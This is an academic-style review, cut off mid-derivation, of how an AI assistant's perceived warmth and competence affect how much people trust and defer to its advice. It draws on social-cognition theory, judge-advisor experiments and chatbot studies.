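# How perceived competence and perceived warmth affect human deference to AI advisors

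## Warmth, competence and how deference to advice is measured

People judge an advisor mainly on whether the advisor is able to get things right and whether the advisor means well. Psychologists call these perceived qualities competence and warmth. They have studied both for decades in how people see one another, and more recently in how people see AI assistants, the chat programs that now answer questions on health, money and law. Developers can make an assistant sound friendlier or more expert without making it more accurate. Researchers who study deference to AI advisors examine whether such changes affect how much weight people give an assistant's judgement relative to their own, and whether warmth and competence have different effects.

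A person with a heavy cold might ask an AI assistant whether leftover antibiotics will help. The right answer is no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Two assistants might both wrongly say yes. One opens with sympathy, praises the person for looking after their health and closes with a smiling emoji, while the other uses clipped clinical vocabulary. If more people take the pills after using one assistant than after using the other, the difference comes from the assistants' manner, because both gave the same wrong advice.

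People might defer more to an assistant that sounds expert, because it seems to know the answer, or to one that sounds friendly, because it seems to be on their side. The assistant's manner might also matter little compared with the answer it gives. Deciding between these possibilities requires clear definitions of warmth and competence, and a measure of deference that distinguishes following an advisor from liking one.

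### What people infer from warmth and competence

The usual starting point is the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002) to explain how people see social groups. They reasoned that people who meet a stranger want to know the stranger's goals towards them and how effectively the stranger will pursue those goals. Warmth is the perception of intent and competence the perception of capability. Nine samples of participants rated a range of groups, and many groups scored high on one dimension and low on the other, whereas earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as plain antipathy. Participants saw elderly people as warm but not very capable, a combination that goes with pity, and rich people as capable but cold, which goes with envy.

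Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, assign friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality to warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy to competence. People infer competence from status. Across 19 nations, the correlation between a group's perceived status and its perceived competence averaged 0.94, and the researchers regard the two as effectively identical. People also see a group as less warm the more it seems to compete with them for power and resources, with an average correlation of −0.52 across groups. If people judge advisors the same way, a professional title or technical vocabulary will raise perceived competence whether or not the advice is good, and a hint that the advisor profits at their expense will lower perceived warmth.

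People also infer warmth and competence from single acts, but they weigh good and bad acts differently for each. Fiske and colleagues describe kind behaviour as weak evidence of a kind character, because people know that anyone can be pleasant when the situation calls for it. One mean or dishonest act counts for much more, since nobody has a social reason to fake it. For competence, a good performance is stronger evidence than a bad one. An able person may slip now and then (Fiske and colleagues cite the absent-minded professor), but a person without the ability cannot produce a skilled performance at will. That last assumption is reasonable for surgery or chess but much less safe for text, because a language model can use a specialist's vocabulary as easily in a wrong answer as in a right one.

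Perceptions of warmth and competence also affect each other. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1946, students formed impressions of a person from a list of adjectives. Changing one word from "warm" to "cold" changed how they interpreted the rest, so that an intelligent person seemed wise if warm and sly if cold. The benefits of competence and warmth in an advisor therefore don't simply add together, because competence is a reason for caution when the advisor has bad intentions.

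There are reasons to expect some of this to apply to software, though how much is an empirical question. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating the Social World*, note that researchers have found the same two dimensions in perceptions of animals and corporations. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people apply social norms and stereotypes to computers, usually without noticing; giving a computer a male or female voice is enough to bring out gender stereotypes. A larger gap is that the model does not cover following advice. Fiske and colleagues used warmth and competence to predict whether people help, attack, associate with or neglect the members of a group, which leaves open how the two perceptions affect deference.

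### Friendliness is not the same as good intent

"Warmth" covers both friendliness and morality, which matter very differently to someone taking advice. A doctor can be charming while having a financial interest in the operation, or brusque while caring a great deal about the patient. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, who represented five rival models of social evaluation, agreed to divide warmth into these two facets and competence into ability and assertiveness. One of the five models describes morality as deep-level intentions and sociability as surface-level demeanour. The evidence supports the division, though the broader pair is still useful. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, tested 1,808 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the USA and found that a two-factor and a four-factor model both fitted the ratings well.

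Dividing warmth and competence into facets helps researchers predict behaviour. Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, measured friendliness with the words "warm" and "friendly", morality with "honest" and "sincere", ability with "capable" and "skilled", and assertiveness with "confident" and "determined". They then asked Americans what they would do in four hypothetical games with money at stake. In the game about advice, the participant chooses between a safe option that pays each person $5 and option B, which splits $10 according to a coin toss, giving the participant either $3 or $7 and the other person the rest. The other person, who has seen the toss, says that B will pay the participant $7 and recommends it. Perceived morality predicted taking the advice better than friendliness, ability or assertiveness did, both for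 imagined people described by a trait and for strangers shown in photographs.

In a different game, participants could let the other person report a secret die roll for them, hoping that person would lie in their favour. Friendliness was the best predictor of this choice, although with photographs assertiveness predicted it about as well. People seem to expect friendly characters to take their side and honest ones to tell them the truth, and the expectation of truth is the useful one for advice. Every advisor in the coin game knows the answer for certain, so that game cannot show whether honesty matters more than ability in general. In a game where the other person had to solve a test question, ability was the best predictor of how much participants would stake. None of the choices involved real payoffs.

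An older model from research on organisations makes a similar distinction. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) holds that people judge trustworthiness on three grounds: ability, meaning skill in the relevant domain; benevolence, meaning a wish to do good to the person who trusts; and integrity, meaning adherence to acceptable principles such as honesty. Ability corresponds to competence. Benevolence corresponds to "good intent" in advice, the belief that the advisor wants what is best for the person advised. Integrity is closely related to benevolence, and the words "honest" and "sincere" in the questionnaire by Koch and colleagues arguably capture integrity better than benevolence. The model does not treat friendly wording as a separate ground. An assistant can adopt a warm tone, with greetings, praise, empathy and emojis, whatever it recommends,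 so a study that varies only the tone has not necessarily changed anyone's belief about good intent.

### Trust, reliance and epistemic authority

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling, a belief or an act. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whose actions one cannot fully monitor or control, and Li and colleagues start from the same idea in their review of trust in AI. Trust in this sense is a state of mind, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate statements. Reliance, by contrast, is the act of following the system's advice.

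Trust and reliance often move together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe how they can diverge. A person may report high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Higher trust ratings after a developer makes an assistant friendlier therefore don't prove that anyone will act differently. Raees and Papangelis also distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

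Deference is slightly narrower than reliance. If someone has already decided not to take antibiotics and an assistant then advises against them, the person acts in line with the advice without deferring to it. Deference requires giving the advisor's judgement weight against one's own, so it is clearest when the two disagree.

The best-known philosophical account of when a person ought to defer is Zagzebski's, and it is demanding. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) restates the theory of her 2012 book, which adapts Joseph Raz's account of political authority to belief. An epistemic authority is a source whose word counts as a reason to believe something. On Zagzebski's "pre-emption thesis", the fact that an authority believes a claim replaces the reasons I already had for or against it, rather than being weighed alongside them. This is justified by my conscientious judgement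 that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the question out myself. Baril, in a review of the book *Epistemic Authority*, notes that thermometers and GPS systems also count as authorities on this account. When the authority is a speaker, Zagzebski adds that I need to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy. Accuracy is close to competence, and sincerity is close to the morality side of warmth, but she does not require friendliness.

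Critics accept that an authority's word deserves weight but deny that it should replace all other reasons. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argued that replacing all one's earlier reasons leads to problematic results. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the problem is worse when the authority is a machine. A doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis pre-emptively, and stops considering the medical reasons against it, gives up an understanding of the case for an unexplained verdict. Lange prefers a "total evidence" view, which treats the system's output as one strong reason among others. On this view, a person should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference when the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably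 reliable source disagrees, or when the person knows something the system has plausibly not taken into account.

Lange adopts Jäger's definition of an authority as someone whom a person rightly believes to be "able, and prepared, to help" with what that person wants to know. The definition requires both ability and willingness, so an expert who won't share what they know, or shares it selectively, doesn't meet it, however learned they are.

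### The judge-advisor experiment

The disagreement between Zagzebski and these critics has a rough counterpart in laboratory studies of how much people keep to their own opinion after receiving advice. The standard method is the judge-advisor system, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Sniezek and Buckley. A participant, the judge, estimates something, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, who is usually absent and unknown, and gives a final answer. Researchers can keep the advice the same and change only how they describe the advisor, for example by telling one group that the advice came from a person and another that it came from a computer.

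The usual score is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a judge first estimates 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150, the weight is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. A person who treated an advisor as Zagzebski recommends would score 1, while on the total-evidence view intermediate scores can be rational.

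On average, people move well under halfway from their first answer towards the advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean weight of advice in this literature. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting to judges who are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the advice. The broadest evidence is in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors described in ways that suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. This information about quality was the only unique predictor of the pooled weight. The result is good evidence that perceived competence affects behaviour,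 but the effect is modest, since even a description suggesting high quality left people closer, on average, to their own first answer than to the advice.

Soll and Larrick warned that averaging this measure across people can hide a mixture of strategies. A mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the judges ignore the advice and the other half copy it. The measure also becomes unstable when the advice is very close to the first estimate, and is undefined when the two are equal.

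Many questions that people ask AI assistants have no intermediate answer, such as whether to take antibiotics for a cold. For yes/no choices, researchers use the switching rate, which is the share of cases in which a person adopts the advised answer after the advice contradicts their first one. If an assistant contradicts participants' first answers 100 times and they switch in 40 of those cases, the rate is 0.40. An experiment that shows the advice from the start cannot measure this rate because it never records a first answer.

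A switching rate is far more informative when researchers split it by whether the advice was right. Suppose a friendlier version of an assistant raises switching from 40% to 55%. Users benefit if the extra switches are all to correct answers, but if they are split equally between correct and incorrect answers, users are following advice more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

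### How much deference is warranted

Following wrong advice is an imperfect sign of undue deference. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its user, working alone, in 70. If the user cannot tell when the assistant is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. The user would then accept all ten wrong answers and get the highest possible score for over-reliance. A fair standard has to depend on what a sensible person could know beforehand about the advisor's accuracy.

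For numerical estimates a standard result from statistics provides one. Let the judge's first estimate miss the truth by a random error with spread (standard deviation) *s*. Let the advice miss by a random error with spread *a*, and also by a bias of size *b* that, for all the judge knows, is as likely to push the answer up as down. The judge gives the advice a weight *w*, so that the final estimate is (1 − *w*) × first + *w* × advice. If the errors are independent, the average squared error of the final estimate is

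(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²(*a*² + *b*²)

and the weight that makes this smallest is

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*² + *b*²)

Because the direction of the bias is unknown, the judge cannot subtract it and can only protect against it by giving the advice less weight. By contrast, a buyer who knows that a seller always overstates a car's value by about a thousand pounds can subtract the thousand and use what remains.

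If a judge's errors have a spread of 20 and an advisor's have a spread of 10 with no bias, the best weight on the advice is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80. If the same advisor has a bias of 20, the best weight falls to 400 / (400 + 100 + 400), or 0.44. The table adds other advisors for the same judge. Its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the final estimate if the judge uses the best weight. Without advice, that error would be 20.

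| Advisor | *a* | *b* | Best weight | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, unbiased | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 |
| Precise, biased | 10 | 20 | 0.44 | 14.9 |
| Perfectly precise, biased | 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 14.1 |
| Imprecise, unbiased | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 14.1 |
| Imprecise, biased | 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 16.3 |

Competence lowers *a*. Good intent lowers at least the part of *b* that comes from an advisor's wish to steer people away from the truth. Because *a* and *b* enter the formula in the same way, neither competence nor good intent matters more by default, and a serious lack of one limits how much the other can raise the best weight. Giving the biased advisor perfect precision raises the best weight only from 0.44 to 0.50, while removing the bias raises it to 0.80. If the advisor were very imprecise and only slightly biased, improving competence would help more.

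Judging whether a weight of advice is too high or too low requires a benchmark. People moved 48% of the way towards well-described advisors, which would be far too little for the unbiased advisor in the first row and slightly too much for the biased one in the second. A change in an assistant's manner that increases deference can therefore bring people closer to the right weight or take them past it, depending on how accurate the assistant is and how much weight they gave it before.

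Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the advice already contains everything the judge knows, and the judge's first estimate only adds error, the best weight on the advice is 1 and pre-emption in Zagzebski's sense is the right policy. If the judge has relevant information that the advisor lacks, such as a symptom the patient forgot to type in, the best weight will usually be below 1. Having such information is the last of Lange's conditions for withholding deference, which suggests that the philosophical dispute depends partly on how often people have it.

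The formula has no term for a warm tone, so warmth should change the weight only as evidence about *a* or *b*. Between people it may be some evidence, since a person who takes the trouble to be kind may also care whether the answer helps, though people already discount kindness because it is easy to fake. The inference is weaker for an AI assistant, because a developer can add greetings and emojis without improving its answers. Clinical vocabulary is a doubtful sign of competence for the same reason. Unless one manner does go with better answers, the two assistants that recommended antibiotics for a cold deserve the same weight, and any difference in how many people take the pills is the effect of manner on deference.

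## The view that competence drives deference and warmth drives liking

One view is that competence affects how much people defer to an AI assistant, while warmth affects how much they like it. People mostly consult an assistant to get something right, so they follow its advice to the extent that they think it is competent. Friendliness makes the conversation more pleasant and may make them feel closer to the assistant, but it gives them no reason to change their minds about, for example, whether they need antibiotics. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises earlier chatbot research along these lines, linking warmth to satisfaction and emotional trust, and competence to trust in the system's performance.

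The case for this view rests on a difference between people and software. A capable stranger may use that capability against others, so it makes sense to check the stranger's intentions first. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that people look for kindness in others first because a person's kindness benefits those around them, while their skill mostly benefits themselves. Most users see a language model as having no self to benefit, so its kindness and skill both serve the user, and skill does so more directly because it produces the answer. Wu and colleagues add that people care more about competence in those they depend on, such as a boss, and someone who needs an answer depends on the assistant in a similar way.

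On this argument, people assume an AI's intentions are good, as they would with a calculator, rather than ignoring its intentions. That assumption can fail. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of robot research in which competence-related traits had the largest effect on trust. But in the paper's own game, where an AI player could keep the participant's money, warmth mattered more than competence. An assistant answering a factual question has no such obvious conflict of interest with the user.

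If this view is right, people should rely more on an assistant that seems more competent. They should like an assistant more if it seems friendlier, but rely on it more only if its friendliness also makes it seem more competent.

### What people value in a language model

Wu and colleagues asked 207 language model users to describe the models in at least three words, then sorted the words with a dictionary psychologists had built to study stereotypes. The odds that a word concerned competence were 2.88 times the odds that it concerned warmth, whereas people judging other people usually attend to warmth first. Most of the warmth words were about morality, and very few were about sociability.

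In a follow-up, 219 users rated how well 49 words fitted language models, and the ratings fell into two groups that roughly matched competence and warmth. "Patient" and "trustworthy", which psychologists normally count as warm traits, were grouped with competence words such as "intelligent" and "practical". Wu and colleagues suggest that users see an assistant's patience as a feature of the program rather than a sign of caring. "Trustworthy" may also mean little more than "reliable" when people apply it to software. If so, asking people how much they trust an AI partly measures how competent they think it is, and studies that measure only stated trust will tend to favour competence.

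The traits people mention first may not be the ones that affect their attitudes, so Wu and colleagues also asked 178 users to rate a model they knew. Perceived competence predicted willingness to keep using the model better than perceived warmth did. A difference of one standard deviation in competence was associated with a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in willingness, compared with 0.19 for warmth. Warmth was the better predictor of liking (0.41, compared with 0.27 for competence). This is partly because the questionnaire measured liking by asking, among other things, whether the model was kind, polite and approachable, and someone who has just rated a model as warm and friendly will probably agree.

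The result for continued use suggests that people return to an assistant mainly for its usefulness rather than its warmth. Companionship may be different. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking versions of a model raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points, with the largest effect at moderate intensity.

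These surveys record impressions that users already had. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the chatbot's behavior. The researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence, varying each trait independently. The 58 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, each talked with all nine combinations twice, discussing biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The table shows the average change in each rating when one trait went from minimal to maximal.

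| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Frustration | −2.16 | −0.74 |
| Closeness | +0.41 | +0.76 |
| Human-likeness | no significant effect | +1.31 |

Competence had a much larger effect on trust than warmth did. The test statistic (χ², which grows with the strength of the evidence for an effect) was 290 for competence and 20 for warmth. The warmth prompts raised perceived warmth by 2.83 points and the competence prompts raised perceived competence by 2.97, so weaker prompting for warmth doesn't explain the gap. Only warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and it also had the larger effect on closeness.

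Another 57 participants talked to versions that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when a version seemed to understand the user's point of view, and participants also rated that version as more competent. Seeming to share the user's feelings did not increase trust. Understanding what someone means is arguably a skill, so these results also fit the view.

The experiment measured trust, not deference, because participants made no decisions. Also, a model instructed to show minimal competence probably gives worse answers as well as less expert-sounding ones. Moving from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, while moving from medium to maximal added only 0.34. People clearly distrust an assistant that performs badly, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about how they choose between two assistants that both perform reasonably well, which is the more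 common situation now.

### Attributed intelligence and advice-taking

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured whether people followed advice. They gave 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It contradicted participants on 39% of questions, and in 58% of those cases they reversed their answer.

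Participants also rated how far ChatGPT was capable of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings formed two groups, which the researchers call intelligence and experience. Intelligence included reasoning, memory and planning, and averaged 59, while experience included happiness, fear and guilt, and averaged 12. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT reversed their answers more often. Each extra ten points of intelligence went with roughly three more reversals per hundred disagreements. People who attributed more experience to it reversed their answers less often, a result that was only just significant on a conventional test (p = 0.042) but that a Bayesian analysis supported more firmly.

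On a separate question, 57% of participants allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25) but didn't follow it more (−0.10), and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation with advice-taking. Stated trust was still useful in this study, since people's trust in ChatGPT on the quiz correlated at 0.58 with how often they took its advice. But a belief about an AI can raise the trust people report without making them defer to it, so a questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that people who thought ChatGPT more conscious deferred to it more.

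Intelligence in this study is close to perceived competence, but experience is only loosely related to warmth, because the capacity to feel is different from friendliness or good intent. The list of experiences included resentment, and an advisor capable of resentment isn't obviously kind. Someone could also believe that ChatGPT feels nothing and still think it gives advice in the user's interest. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source on factual questions. If so, the negative result reflects doubts about reliability and doesn't show how people respond to an assistant they simply find friendly.

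The result is also correlational. All participants received advice under the same label, and the researchers did not try to make ChatGPT seem more intelligent to some than to others. People who are enthusiastic about technology may both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and follow its advice, without one causing the other. Following the advice is less likely to have raised the ratings, because participants who rated ChatGPT before the quiz and those who rated it afterwards gave similar scores.

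The extra deference had little to do with the quality of the advice. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants working alone were right 62.7% of the time, so reversing their answers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.1%. People who received more accurate advice didn't follow it more or think ChatGPT more intelligent. They seem to have relied on what they already believed about ChatGPT. That was sensible if they expected the real system to know populations better than they did, but it shows that a reputation for competence can lead people to follow an advisor whose answers are no better than their own.

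### Greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, tested friendly wording directly by having 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, players saw only the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later and score nothing. Both agents used the same expressions of confidence, but one opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!"

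The greetings raised perceived warmth by 33%, perceived competence by 8% and reliance by 1.7%. Even "I'm happy to help!", which raised perceived warmth by 49%, raised reliance by only 2.9%. As the view predicts, reliance changed very little although the agent seemed much friendlier. Players had no answer to assess, so the agent's manner could easily have influenced them. In another experiment in the same paper, the wording of the agent's confidence made far more difference.

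Zhou and colleagues then examined which perceptions were associated with the changes in reliance. Perceived competence explained 33% of the variance, perceived warmth 7% and perceived human-likeness 6%, so they concluded that competence was the dominant factor. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the greetings' average effect, because the researchers assigned the greetings but not the perceptions, which players reported in a questionnaire after the game.

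The results for individual greetings also don't fully fit the conclusion. "Thank you for the question!" raised perceived competence by 10% and reliance by 1.1%, while an offer to assist raised competence by 5% and reliance by 1.7%. Some of this difference is probably noise, because the experiment tested five greetings and the effects were small. The experiment is good evidence that a greeting has little effect on reliance, but weaker evidence about what causes that effect.

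### How warmth and competence raise each other

Saying "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem more competent, even though the phrase contains no information about what the agent knows. Psychologists call this the halo effect, where a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgements of them in others.

Perceived competence and perceived warmth affect each other. When Kadambi and colleagues made their chatbot more competent, its perceived warmth rose by 0.86 points, and when they made it warmer, its perceived competence rose by 0.40. Competence may have had the larger effect because people find a clear and useful answer considerate in itself. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, a pessimistic attitude lowered an agent's perceived competence by 0.37 points, about as much as rational reasoning raised it.

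An agent that seems warmer doesn't always seem more competent. *Watching AI Think* (2026) found that a chatbot seemed warmer when it showed users emotionally supportive "thinking" than when it showed none (4.71 against 4.01), but perceived competence did not change significantly. When people compare two groups, they sometimes judge the warmer one to be less competent. *Expected Hierarchical Integration Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group* cites a study in which French and Belgian participants agreed that the French were more competent and the Belgians warmer. The players in the trivia game compared two agents, however, and judged the friendlier one to be slightly more competent.

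On this view, a warm tone can increase deference only through a halo effect, by making an assistant seem more competent. To test this, researchers usually measure both perceptions and check whether warmth still predicts reliance after controlling for competence. The test works only if enough people find the assistant warm but incompetent, or competent but cold. Otherwise, the data can't separate the two effects. *Too old to telework?*, a study of hiring, had this problem. The effects of warmth and competence both weakened when the researchers put them in the same analysis, so they examined each one separately.

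The same difficulty affects the trivia game. The shares of variance that Zhou and colleagues attribute to competence, warmth and human-likeness add up to 46%, but all three together, along with differences between individual players, explained only 34%. Competence could explain almost everything that warmth could. Perhaps the greetings increased reliance by making the agent seem more competent. But players may also have formed a single good or bad impression of the agent and used it to answer every question about it. In that case, competence would appear to matter more than warmth if the question about competence measured that general impression more precisely, even if warmth mattered just as much.

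The outcome also depends on what researchers vary, since changing an agent's selfishness will tend to show that warmth matters, and changing its skill will tend to show that competence does. In *A social cognition perspective on human–computer trust* (2018), computer agents behaved selfishly or unselfishly, and perceived warmth statistically accounted for the effect on trusting behaviour. Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) asked participants to imagine a humanlike AI and found that warmth and competence both helped to explain a greater willingness to cooperate with it.

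Varying the two traits separately, as Kadambi and colleagues did, allows a better test. Suppose that trust rises by *p* points for each point of perceived competence and by *q* points for each point of perceived warmth, and that the prompts affect trust in no other way. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised perceived competence by 2.97, perceived warmth by 0.86 and trust by 2.31. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised them by 0.40, 2.83 and 0.60. So

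2.97*p* + 0.86*q* = 2.31

0.40*p* + 2.83*q* = 0.60

and solving the two equations gives *p* ≈ 0.75 and *q* ≈ 0.11. A point of perceived competence was worth about seven times as much trust as a point of perceived warmth. Of the 0.60 points of trust that the warmth prompts added, about half came from the chatbot seeming more competent (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30) and about half from its seeming warmer.

This estimate is rough because *q* is small enough that sampling error could account for much of it, and because the warmth prompts may have changed the answers in ways that participants noticed but had no scale to rate. Taken at face value, the estimate supports the claim that competence matters much more than warmth for stated trust, but it counts against the stronger claim that warmth has no effect of its own.

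The equivalent calculation for deference would require an experiment that varied warmth and competence separately and recorded decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) did part of this by varying a chatbot's warmth and measuring whether people changed their decisions after talking to it. Warmth had no significant effect on reliance, and of the kinds of trust participants reported, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection.

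## The view that people judge an advisor's intentions first

Friendly wording had little effect on reliance in these experiments, but the experiments gave people little reason to doubt that the chatbot was acting in their interest. On a rival view, that doubt matters more than anything else about an advisor. An advisor's ability helps people only if the advisor uses it on their behalf. A skilled financial advisor who earns commission on a bad pension can argue for it more convincingly than an unskilled one, so a client who suspects the commission has reason to wish the advisor were less skilled. On this view, people should therefore judge an advisor's intentions before giving any credit for ability.

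In a simple model of the argument, an advisor has ability *c*, from zero upwards, and intent *i*, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (entirely on the person's side). If the benefit of following the advice is *i* × *c*, intent determines whether the advice helps or harms, and greater ability makes the effect larger. With *i* at −0.5, raising *c* from 2 to 4 doubles the harm from 1 to 2. The model assumes that people follow the advice in full. Someone who suspects a bias can give the advice less weight, as in the benchmark formula, and may still gain from a skilled but biased advisor. The argument is strongest when people can't discount the advice, for example when they must choose one advisor or hand over their money.

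If people judge an advisor's intentions first, information about intent should affect them more than information about ability. Ability should also matter much less in a hostile advisor than in a well-meaning one, and might even count against the hostile one. The second prediction is more distinctive, because the first would also hold if people only cared somewhat more about intent than ability.

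### Evidence from how people judge one another

Fiske and colleagues argue that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight, because a stranger's intentions mattered more for survival than the stranger's ability to act on them. People recognise words for warm traits faster than words for competent ones. When they see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgements of its trustworthiness are also more reliable than their judgements of its competence. Warmth and competence together explained 97% of the variance in how favourably people rated 200 trait words. Warmth had a clearly larger weight (0.58, against 0.42 for competence), but not by enough to make competence secondary. Research by the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke fits the *i* × *c* model better, because warmth predicted whether an impression was good or bad and competence predicted how extreme it was.

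Wojciszke's later work shows that the order can reverse. *The primacy of communion over agency and its reversals in evaluations* (Wojciszke and Abele, 2008) uses "communion" and "agency" for qualities close to warmth and competence. Communion mattered more when people judged distant acquaintances, but agency mattered more when they judged close friends or themselves. In a second study, agency mattered more to people's overall view of a supervisor if they depended on that supervisor, and communion mattered more if they did not. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that an assistant's competence matters more when people depend on it.

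However, Abele and colleagues cite work in which morality mattered more than competence in impressions of prospective supervisors. Perhaps people choose a boss for character and care more about skill once their own success depends on that boss. If the same is true of AI, people would weigh intent most when deciding which assistant to use, and ability most when deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

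A more serious challenge comes from a replication of Asch's "warm" and "cold" experiment, which textbooks often cite as the earliest evidence that warmth comes first. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Nauts and colleagues (2014) repeated the relevant parts of Asch's work with 1,023 people, following a plan they had published in advance. Participants read a list of one person's traits, described that person and ranked the traits by importance. When the list included both "warm" and "intelligent", 55.3% ranked "intelligent" first and 19.5% ranked "warm" first, the latter share not reliably different from chance. Participants mentioned the two traits about equally often in their descriptions. Replacing "warm" with "cold" did make the descriptions much less favourable, while replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no difference.

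The replication does not refute the wider claim. Asch's list contained several competence words and only one warmth word, and people may not know which traits influenced them. Nauts and colleagues accept that more recent research supports a central role for warmth. But their results remove one of the best-known pieces of evidence for a general rule and show that the importance of warmth depends heavily on what else people know about a person. Some participants, for example, interpreted a person's warmth as a way of manipulating others.

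Researchers also disagree about why warmth would come first. *Why Warmth Matters More Than Competence* proposes that our ancestors' potential partners differed more in warmth than in competence, so warmth was the better guide for choosing among them. On this account, intentions are not inherently more important than abilities. People who think the main AI assistants have similar intentions but differ in how often they are right would then do better to compare their competence. A scandal about one company's motives could make intentions the more useful comparison.

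### Sending money to an AI agent

The strongest recent evidence that intent matters more for AI comes from a game that Samson and Zaleskiewicz ran with 400 US residents, a sample representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant picked another player from a list of eight letters and read a three-sentence description of that player. The description called the player either a human or an AI agent, and either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". It also rated the player's skill in the game as 1/10 or 10/10. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations.

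Both players started with 10 tokens, each worth a penny. The participant could send any number of tokens to the other player, and the researchers tripled whatever was sent. The other player could then return any amount. The researchers measured trust by the number of tokens the participant sent, so the decision involved real money, although the sums were tiny.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth had a larger effect than competence overall. Partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.10 for warmth and 0.01 for competence. People sent an average of 6.3 tokens to high-warmth players and 4.2 to low-warmth ones, compared with 5.6 to skilled players and 4.9 to unskilled ones. The effect of warmth was about twice as large for AI agents as for humans, although the researchers had predicted that warmth would matter more for human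 players and competence for AI agents.

| Description of the other player | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Wants what's best for you" | 6.31 tokens | 6.32 tokens |
| "Wants what's best for them" | 4.85 tokens | 3.47 tokens |

Weak wording for competence doesn't explain the gap, since the descriptions changed perceived competence by 2.62 points on a seven-point scale and perceived warmth by only 1.90. The number of tokens changed by about 1.1 per point of perceived warmth and 0.26 per point of perceived competence.

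Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that a self-interested AI reminds people of the fear that machines will turn against humanity, but they did not measure that fear. A simpler explanation may be that participants doubted an AI agent would feel the pressure to be fair that most self-interested people still feel. The difference between humans and AI agents also needs to be replicated, because it was only just significant (p = 0.04).

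The rules of the game explain much of the advantage for warmth. Suppose a participant sends *x* tokens and the other player returns a share *r* of the tripled amount. The participant finishes with

(10 − *x*) + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*

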